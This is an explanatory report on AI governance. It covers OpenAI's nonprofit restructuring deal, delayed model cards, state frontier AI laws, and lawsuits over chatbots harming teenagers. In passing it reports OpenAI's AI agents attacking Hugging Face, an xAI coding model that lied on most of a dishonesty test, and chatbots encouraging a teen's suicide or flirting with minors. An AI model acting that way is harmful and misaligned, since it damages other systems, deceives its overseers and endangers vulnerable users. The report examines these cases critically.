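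Under the MoU, the PBC must provide, free of charge, the staff and services the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee lacks staff, the Foundation's directors have either not asked for it or not insisted, and most of those directors also sit on the PBC's board.

The first severe test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. The committee was to oversee the company's investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier warning signs, and listed the mission-only rule as potentially breached. This is a suspicion rather than a finding, since directors who consider only safety can still make a bad decision or never hear about the problem.

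The MoU gave the Foundation a year to ensure that at least one director besides Kolter served only on its own board. In July it added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are OpenAI customers, to both boards. On 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board only. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who led OpenAI's work from 2017 to 2021 on aligning AI with human intentions. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee and can attend PBC board meetings without a vote.

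The OpenAI Foundation needed another such director to meet the deadline, and the Hugging Face attack probably contributed to its choice of a prominent safety expert. The Foundation said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and credited the two attorneys general with helping to strengthen the framework.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a website published for the agreement's first anniversary in October 2026, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition almost certainly wrote the site, which quotes the coalition's May letter to Bonta as its own. The report card pointed out that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still served on both boards, and said that Christiano's appointment looked like a public relations move. That is a little unfair given his expertise, but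 the nine directors who also owe duties to the PBC can outvote him and Kolter.

The report card is less reliable on safety. It says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since dropping references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. But its list includes the team that Sutskever and Leike led, which OpenAI broke up in May 2024, long before the deal. It also treats the change of wording as a retreat from the mission, while Not For Private Gain counted the commitment to keep the mission as met. The MoU protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so OpenAI could reword its mission statement elsewhere without breaking the agreement.

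The Foundation has been slow to spend its new wealth. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. It planned to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March, or about 0.6% of the $167 billion it reported in its tax filing. Most of that wealth is in shares of a private company, so the Foundation can't easily spend much of it at once, though it could sell more than $1 billion worth.

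### Did the officials concede too much?

Critics of the deal compare it with the old arrangement, in which the charity's board in principle ran the whole business and could put the mission first in every decision. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* argues that the new terms are weaker because profit can now influence everything outside safety and security. Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan but still contrary to the mission. If the law requires a charity's assets to serve its purpose, a deal that advances that purpose less than the old arrangement did is hard to justify, even if a worse one was proposed.

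The safeguards also depend heavily on people with conflicting duties. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, which helped lead the coalition, told CalMatters that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest here". The MoU requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training in their duties, but training won't help much when they have to decide whether to delay a product the PBC badly wants to sell. The Foundation's board is even free to give up its Class N shares, and with them most of its control. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), which compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, concludes that all three ultimately resolve such conflicts in favour of financial interest.

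The public also cannot check whether the charity got a fair price. Two members of EyesOnOpenAI wrote in a July 2026 commentary that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the price was fair (Aguilar and Bracy 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*). Jennings had Moelis examine the deal, which weakens their claim, but neither state appears to have published a valuation. Bonta's side of the agreement relies on OpenAI's representation that the deal was fair. Its preamble also includes six clauses about OpenAI's jobs, growth and commitment to California, which had little to do with protecting a charity but may have mattered to an elected official.

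The officials' defenders can reply that the alternative was a lawsuit. Bonta and Jennings would have had to persuade a court that the nonprofit's directors were breaking their duties, and Delaware courts generally defer to directors who act in good faith and without conflicts. OpenAI could have argued that it needed tens of billions of dollars to pursue its mission, and that investors would not provide the money under the old rules. If the officials had lost, they might have ended up with the December 2024 plan and no say over safety. By settling, they secured court-enforceable commitments that no statute required of a PBC, and Bonta reserved all his rights.

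The nonprofit's earlier control was also weaker in practice than on paper. Its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. Obsolete cites OpenAI's scandals under nominal nonprofit control as a sign that corporate governance has limits. Even EyesOnOpenAI commended Bonta for listening to its concerns when the deal became public, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*, though it still objected to the lack of independence and to how OpenAI had valued the assets.

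The risk of losing in court was a good reason for the officials to settle, and probably to give up on nonprofit control of the whole business, but it doesn't explain the vaguer terms well. The officials could have asked OpenAI to publish the safety committee's powers, or to fill most of the Foundation's board with people who held no other position in the company. Refusing would have been expensive for OpenAI, because $20 billion of SoftBank's investment depended on the deal. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told CalMatters that the committee needed more independence to work well.

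Bonta has continued to scrutinize OpenAI since the agreement. Aguilar and Bracy wrote in July that his office, responding to a records request, had told EyesOnOpenAI it was still investigating the company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, names both the Foundation and the PBC as defendants, though it brings the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

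## Late model cards and missing safety frameworks

Bonta and Jennings got OpenAI to accept conditions that a court could enforce, but no one could enforce the promises developers made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. Those promises were public, however, so anyone could compare them with what a company published when it released a model. Between March and July 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released an important model without a model card, and critics responded by quoting the companies' own promises.

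### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. The company said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published nothing about how it had tested the model for dangers. Within days it had opened the model to hundreds of millions of free users, according to TIME.

On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that model cards were "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no card yet because the release was "experimental", and that the production version would have one. By 9 April Google had still not published a card, and *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) listed the pledges that the company appeared to have broken. Google had also not told the two reporters whether the British or American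 government's AI institute had tested the model.

Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The six-page card mentioned no outside testers. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager", as Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. He suspected that Google hadn't finished its safety tests, but said it might instead have a new policy of withholding results until the model was available to all its users.

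On 28 April Google added 17 pages of test results, which showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. This version mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. A longer report followed in late June.

On 29 August PauseAI UK, a group that campaigns for a halt to developing the most powerful AI, published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Its volunteers had emailed their members of parliament, and 60 UK lawmakers had signed, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, some from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name the outsiders who test each model and say when they test it.

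A Google spokesperson said the company was fulfilling its public commitments, "including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google also told TIME two things it had not told reporters in April: the outside testers included three private groups, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and the UK's AI Security Institute had received the model only after its public release. The letter probably prompted this disclosure, which met part of the third demand, but only for one model. Google's replies offered no timetable and no new definition of deployment.

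### Did Google break its word?

The text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments published commits companies to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations", and the uses a model is and isn't suited to. It sets no deadline, and neither did the companies' White House commitment to publish reports on significant new models. Read literally, both allow a company to publish a model card three weeks after releasing the model.

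Zach Stein-Perlman, who created AI Lab Watch, a website that graded developers on safety, raised this objection to the lawmakers' letter. He also thought public release was the wrong moment to focus on, because most of the risk comes from models that developers use internally. He considered Google one of the three best companies at publishing its test results, far ahead of Meta and xAI.

His point about internal use is good, but the promise's lack of a deadline is a weak defence for Google. People need to know about a model's dangers when they start using it, and most readers of the promise would have expected the report by then. A short delay might be reasonable, since a strict deadline could lead staff to rush their tests, but Google could have asked for that leeway in the text it signed.

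Two other commitments caused Google more trouble. One was to assess a model's risks at every stage, "including before deploying that model or system", and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google says it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. The UK institute didn't yet have the model, so its findings can't have influenced the decision to release it, but "as appropriate" lets a company decide that it doesn't need outside evaluations. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* accuses the company of breaking only the spirit of this commitment.

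The other commitment was to explain how, if at all, "external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing risks. PauseAI calls Google's silence on this an explicit breach, and this is the strongest of the charges. Reporters asked Google a direct question in April, and it did not answer until late August. A yes or no was unlikely to reveal a trade secret. Google could argue that the commitment covers its general process rather than each model, but Stein-Perlman came to agree that, on balance, Google had not fully complied.

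### GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, two days before Google published its model card. OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", so it would not get a separate system card (TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025)).

OpenAI's defence was better than Google's. The Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and OpenAI's own reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model whose safety tests had found some risks below the company's limits. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that without a new report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 exceeded those limits.

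A month later OpenAI launched a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish its internal test results more often, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. The hub partly addressed critics' complaints, but the company still maintained that GPT-4.1 didn't need a model card.

xAI was later still. It had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by the French summit in February 2025. That month it published a draft made up largely of placeholders, and said a revised version would follow within three months. The Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies on a dashboard called Watchtower, pointed out in May that xAI had missed its own deadline. The fuller *xAI Risk Management Framework*, from xAI (2025), carries the date 20 August.

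Meanwhile, xAI had released Grok 4 in July without a model card, and it did not answer Fortune's questions about whether one existed (Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of safety reporting "reckless", and Boaz Barak of OpenAI made a similar complaint. Both worked for competitors, but they knew what other developers normally publish. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he did not give the results, which was what the critics were complaining about.

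xAI's card for Grok 4 carries the same date as the full framework, about six weeks after the release. It may have gone online later than that, because TIME was still reporting on 29 August that xAI had published no safety report for the model.

The criticism probably made xAI act sooner, but European law gave it another reason. In late July it agreed to sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which also requires a safety framework. The legal duties behind that code took effect on 2 August.

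### Scoring the companies

The Midas Project (2025) released its Seoul Commitment Tracker in February 2025, just after the deadline for publishing frameworks. It found that most of the 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not done everything they promised. A company failed if it missed one component, whereas Wang and colleagues gave credit for each part of the White House promises and found an average score of 53%. The two results therefore can't be used to judge whether companies kept one set of promises better than the other.

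The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) judged the quality of companies' safety work more broadly. The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, gathered evidence on 33 indicators in six areas, and a panel of outside experts used it to grade the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C-. xAI and Meta each got a D. The grades depend on the experts' opinions about good practice, so a low grade doesn't prove that a company broke a promise.

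The index also gave each company specific advice. It told xAI to publish its evaluations in future model cards and to bring its draft framework up to the standard of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks. xAI replaced the draft about a month later.

### Did later cards arrive on time?

If criticism changed what the companies did, their later model cards should have arrived sooner. The first three models below are the ones critics complained about in 2025.

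| Model | Release | Card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | No card |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Dated 20 August 2025 | About six weeks or more |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | None |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Early February 2026 | With the model | None |
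| Gemini 3 Deep Think update | 12 February 2026 | None of its own | A week, if it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 19 February 2026 | With the model | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Mid-November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | A few days at most |

The change is clear, but the evidence that it lasted is strongest for OpenAI, because this selection includes neither Gemini 4 nor any Grok model from 2026. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that the company began releasing the model on 3 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the same date. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November.

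It is less clear that critics caused the change. OpenAI had less to change than the other two, because it usually published on time. It released a safety report with its o3 and o4-mini models in the same week that it refused to publish one for GPT-4.1. Its other lapse that year was publishing the report for its Deep Research tool 22 days late. California law also required prompt publication from January 2026, so a company that published on time that year may only have been obeying the law.

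The cards for Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro are better evidence because they came before California's law took effect, from the two companies that critics had attacked most for being late. But the EU's rules were already in force and California had passed its law, so criticism was probably one cause among several. Some of it may have worked by persuading legislators. In April 2025, Bankston told Fortune that if companies kept failing to honour their commitments, lawmakers would have to set transparency requirements that companies couldn't avoid.

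The Deep Think update shows that the lawmakers' question about what counts as a release was still unanswered. Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini spends longer reasoning. The updated version scored 84.6% on a hard reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the old evaluations applied, and added that the company had done extra safety tests.

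A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher concludes that Deep Think had probably been running on the new model all along. She wrote for the Midas Project's newsletter, but the jump in the score makes her suspicion reasonable.

### What a punctual card leaves out

A company can publish a model card on time and still ignore its own rules. In its August 2025 framework, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for writing code. Gallagher argues that dishonesty may be more dangerous in coding models, since they often act on their own. Grok 4.1's thinking version later scored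 49%, just under the limit. The published scores let outsiders see the problem but did not stop xAI from releasing the coding model.

A card also contains only what the developer chose to test and report. The Future of Life Institute asked Google to publish results for models without their safety guardrails, because a model that refuses to help with a weapon can look less capable than it is. If someone later gets around the refusals, the original score will have understated the danger.

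The GPT-6 Astra card names the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research as outside testers, whereas Google would not name its outside testers to reporters in April 2025. But readers of the card still have to take much of the developer's own testing on trust, and a developer's staff may have been using a model for months before its card is published.

### From promise to duty

Unlike the Seoul text, California's Senate Bill 53 sets a deadline. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. If the law had applied in March 2025, Google would have had to publish much of what it held back, unless it could show that it had released the model mainly to evaluate it, which would have been hard to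 argue for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

The law also addresses part of Stein-Perlman's objection. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The California Legislature exempted the summaries from the public records law, so watchdog groups cannot read them.

New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks from 1 January 2027. They will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the two laws with a third in Illinois, which will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

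California and New York largely let companies decide what their frameworks contain. Just before Senate Bill 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document for legal compliance instead of submitting its existing safety policy. Gallagher writes that the new document defines levels of risk without binding safeguards for them, while the detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy. xAI (2025) rewrote its framework on 30 December, two days before the law took effect, and added a sentence stating that it complied.

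*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the basic approach. Because companies have much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, then checks their claims. The paper also says that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Until it does, the law will rely more on trusting companies than on checking their claims.

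### The Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project made its first accusation under the new law in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy. The framework required safeguards meant to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

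OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure that kind of independence, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Even if OpenAI had always intended its reading, it could have corrected the framework before releasing the model instead of explaining itself in the system card.

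The second complaint, made in September, is easier to check. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. In it, the company promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of human control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the company gave no tiers in its system cards for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

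OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied, and pointed to the tests it had published under its older Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project answered that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control. On the public evidence, The Midas Project has the better case. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but the law requires large developers to publish summaries of such assessments.

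California has not announced any penalty over either complaint. In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. At the end of September it subpoenaed OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face and said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). Senate Bill 53 did not cover that attack (Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026)), and Attorney General Bonta's November lawsuit over it relies on other laws.

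The state can collect at most $1 million per violation under Senate Bill 53. Gallagher compares that with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion, which is 730,000 times as large.

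## Lawsuits, regulators and reporting on chatbots and minors

A company that loses a lawsuit over a child's death may owe far more than the maximum penalty under California's frontier AI law, and many families can sue at once. Between October 2024 and August 2026, Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta changed how their chatbots treat teenagers, often within days or weeks of a lawsuit, a news report or a demand from officials.

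Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, most of them created by other users. It isn't a frontier developer, but Google was a defendant in the main lawsuits against it, and those cases became a model for the later ones against OpenAI.

| Company | Event | Change that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Megan Garcia sues, 22 October 2024 | Limits on sexual conversations with minors, the same day |
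| Character.AI | Two Texas families sue, 9 December 2024 | A separate model for teenagers, 12 December |
| Character.AI | More lawsuits, a federal inquiry and a Senate bill, September and October 2025 | End of open-ended chat for under-18s, announced 29 October |
| OpenAI | The Raine family sues, 26 August 2025 | Parental controls, announced 2 September and launched that month |
| OpenAI | Parents testify in the Senate, 16 September 2025 | Age prediction, announced the same day and introduced in January 2026 |
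| OpenAI | Florida sues, June 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens, 18 August |
| Meta | Reuters reports on internal chatbot rules, 14 August 2025 | Interim limits for teenagers, 29 August |
| Meta | Federal inquiry, September 2025 | Parental controls for AI characters, announced in October |
| Meta | New Mexico's lawsuit nears trial, January 2026 | Teenagers lose access to AI characters |

### Character.AI and the Garcia case

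Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. She sued the company, its two founders and Google, alleging that the app was a defective product and had caused his death. Her lawyers argued that Google shared the blame because the founders had developed the underlying technology while working there, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026).

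eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that on the day Garcia sued, Character.AI introduced measures to block sexual conversations with minors. Setzer had died eight months earlier, so the lawsuit and its publicity look like a more immediate cause than his death. The company must have started work on the measures before that day, but it may well have known that a lawsuit was coming.

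The second change is harder to credit to the second lawsuit. Character.AI announced its teen model three days after the Texas families sued, but said it had developed the model over the previous month, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). Work on the model therefore probably began after Garcia's suit but before the Texas suit, which may have affected little more than the date of the announcement.

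The teen model did not solve the problem. In September 2025 two child-safety groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, published a test in which adults posed as children on accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17. The groups counted 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of conversation, about 13 an hour. Both groups campaign for stricter rules and used their own definition of harm, but even a much narrower definition would have left a large number.

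The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with an adult reporter after she said she was a child. Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that Character.AI later took down several of the chatbots the Bureau had flagged.

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it would limit them to two hours a day, with the limit falling over the following weeks. They could still make videos and stories with the characters. The company cited questions from regulators as one reason, an unusually direct acknowledgement of outside pressure. The day before the announcement, two senators had introduced a bill that would ban AI companions for minors.

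This change was substantive because Character.AI stopped offering its main product to users under 18, and anyone with a teenager's account could check whether it had done so. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, tells parents in its guide to the app that the restriction applies. But the restriction works only if Character.AI knows who is under 18, and child-safety advocates who praised the decision still had doubts about the age checks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

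### The ruling on chatbot speech

Character.AI and Google had tried to end Garcia's case before either side had to hand over evidence. They argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred all her claims, and that the app was not a product under product liability law. Judge Anne Conway rejected most of their arguments in May 2025 (Moen 2026, *ai chatbot lawsuits*, drawing on the court record).

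Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She did let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, so the First Amendment could have come up again later. She also ruled that the app was a product as far as Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. A complaint that the app let in a 14-year-old without checking his age could go ahead on that basis, but one about a character's harmful opinion would be much harder to bring.

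FIRE, a free-speech group, argues in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades and that Conway's analysis was cursory. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she was wrong. They have a point, since people read a chatbot's words much as they read a novel's, and denying those words any protection could let officials punish a company for answers they dislike. But even if a higher court had agreed with them, Garcia could still have argued that the company should have checked her son's age.

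On 7 January 2026, before a higher court could rule, Garcia told the court that she had reached a settlement in principle with Character.AI, its founders and Google. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the same defendants also settled four other cases. The companies did not publish the terms, and Nolan found no admission of liability in the court filings.

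Miller (2026), in *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*, pointed out that Character.AI and Google avoided the risk of a trial by settling, while social media companies facing similar claims were only weeks from one. The families got an outcome without years of appeals, but the public did not get to see the evidence a trial would have produced. Garcia formally dropped her case for good on 15 October 2026, after courts approved the settlements.

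Three days earlier, Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The company had also struggled to make money, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the reason. Investors had valued it at more than $1 billion in 2023, but Disney agreed to buy some of its assets for $20 million, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy* (2026).

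Character.AI's bankruptcy makes it less certain that the under-18 policy will last, since a buyer may have different plans for the app. According to Nguyen's *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers* (2026), Oregon and a bipartisan coalition of other states asked for protections for children in the bankruptcy. Buyers may also want the record of what users told their chatbots. In *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office warned that a sale raised serious concerns about users' privacy.

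### OpenAI after the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discouraged him from turning to his family. They also alleged that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ending the conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing in court that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

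On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A week later it announced parental controls, and it launched them before the end of September. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, change some settings, and receive an alert in certain high-risk situations.

The Raine case was probably the main reason OpenAI acted so quickly, but the company had other reasons to act that month. Google already offered parents some control over children's use of its Gemini chatbot. On 5 September, attorneys general Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings wrote to OpenAI about children's safety, when the company still needed them not to oppose its restructuring. OpenAI had announced the controls by then, so their letter can't have prompted the plan, but it gave the company a strong reason to carry it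 out.

OpenAI announced age prediction on 16 September, hours before Adam's father and Garcia testified to a Senate subcommittee. Garcia (2025) told the senators that chatbots' memory could capture "a psychiatric profile of our kids". A third parent, testifying as Jane Doe, said that Garcia's lawsuit had given her the courage to bring her own against Character.AI (Doe, 2025).

Since January 2026 OpenAI has used a model to estimate whether each user is under 18, based on signals such as how old the account is, when the person is active and what they talk about. If the model classifies someone as a minor, ChatGPT applies stricter settings. Adults wrongly classified as minors can prove their age.

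A system that estimates users' ages will miss some teenagers and wrongly flag some adults. For example, if 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to teenagers, a model that correctly identifies 90% of the teenagers but wrongly flags 5% of the adults would apply the stricter settings to 90 teenagers and miss ten. It would also require 45 adults to prove their age or accept a version meant for children. OpenAI could catch more of the ten missed teenagers by lowering the threshold for flagging an account, but it would also flag more adults.

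Age prediction was also supposed to let OpenAI offer adult content. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company would allow erotica for verified adults from December. OpenAI missed that date, postponed the feature again, and put it on hold indefinitely in March 2026. Concern about minors' access was probably one reason, though OpenAI was also dropping side projects to concentrate on its main products. Nobody had won a ban on adult content, and OpenAI made no binding promise to exclude it.

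### How well ChatGPT for Teens worked

In August 2026 OpenAI brought its protections for teenagers together as ChatGPT for Teens. These features and filters apply within ChatGPT to accounts that OpenAI knows or suspects belong to users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI promised more parental alerts, a study mode that gives hints instead of answers, and a chatbot that would behave less like a friend.

The most detailed independent test is the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a research group within the advocacy organisation Common Sense Media. The researchers first tested ChatGPT in July and early August, before the launch. After the launch, they checked that their accounts had the new features and ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts. They tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch, so they could see what had changed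 as well as how well the product worked.

| Safeguard | Result after the launch |
|---|---|
| Refusing explicit sexual roleplay | Held up |
| Alerting parents to talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating | No alerts on more than a dozen new linked accounts |
| Referring users in crisis to help | Missed more than one in four warranted referrals |
| Five severe harms with a 95% pass mark | Fell short on three |
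| Identifying teenagers registered as adults | Never switched the test accounts, even when testers said they were 13 |
| Study mode | Students could get around it easily |

Some protections were worse after the launch than before it. The researchers did receive parental alerts from accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. OpenAI may have designed the alerts that way to avoid frightening parents over a single remark, but a parent would expect an alert about a clear statement of suicidal thoughts even the day after linking an account.

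The testers were not teenagers in distress. OpenAI could also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds for reasons unrelated to the teen features, so the comparison doesn't show exactly what caused each difference. The institute takes money from industry, including from companies whose products it tests, though it says it has full editorial independence. Its rating of "unacceptable risk" reflects its own standards. The finding that alerts were missing is harder to dispute, because it depends only on whether a parent received a message.

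Tom Siegel, who led the research, told NPR that his team recommended that teenagers not use the product at all (NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026)). In response to the wider criticism, OpenAI said that no system could be perfect and that its protections for young users were better than those of many competitors. That may be true, but the test measured the product against OpenAI's promises, and the product failed to meet several of them.

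OpenAI's response to the Raine case was real but incomplete. The company built new tools that outsiders can test, but parents who rely on them may be less watchful as a result.

### Meta's chatbot rules

Reuters reported on 14 August 2025 that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots had allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The rules ran to more than 200 pages, and Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved them. Meta confirmed the document was genuine but said the examples were wrong and contradicted its policies.

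Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them and before the article appeared. The reporter's questions almost certainly caused the removal, since staff had approved the rules and Meta gave no sign that it had been about to change them. The concession was easy because nobody was prepared to defend the passages in public.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry the next day and asked Meta for every draft of the rules, the names of the people responsible and what the company had told regulators. Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee, so his requests carried more weight than those Senator Grassley had sent OpenAI a year earlier. Forty-four attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies on 25 August, warning, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it."

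Four days after that letter, Meta announced interim rules. It would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or potentially inappropriate romantic subjects with teenagers, and to point them to expert help. It would also limit teenagers to some of its AI characters, chatbots with invented personalities. These rules went beyond what Reuters had exposed, so the senators and attorneys general probably had some influence on them. In October Meta announced controls that would let parents block AI characters and see which topics their children discussed with the characters.

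The firmest change came in January 2026, when Meta said it would remove teenagers' access to AI characters until it had a new version with parental controls. Teenagers kept access to Meta's general AI assistant. At the time, New Mexico was about to take the company to trial over children's safety on its platforms and had filed internal Meta messages about the chatbots. The state said the messages showed that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had resisted stricter limits that his safety staff wanted. Meta said the state had chosen the messages selectively.

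Meta called the removal temporary from the start. Unlike Character.AI, it could wait, because AI characters were a small part of its business and removing them meant giving up much less.

### How the pressures reinforced one another

Each kind of pressure could make the others more effective. Internal records released in a family's lawsuit can lead an official to open an investigation, and a company facing several cases at once has more reason to change its product than to fight each one.

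The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can order companies to report on how they do business without first accusing them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to find out how they tested companion chatbots, how they made money from users' attention and what they did to protect children. The companies had to answer, whereas they could have ignored a letter from a watchdog group. The Commission can use what it learns in a public study or a later case.

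State attorneys general can sue under consumer protection laws, which often set a penalty for each violation. If the penalty were $10,000 and a court counted a separate violation for each of 20,000 teenagers, it could impose $200 million. The state also doesn't have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death if it can show that the company misled parents about safety.

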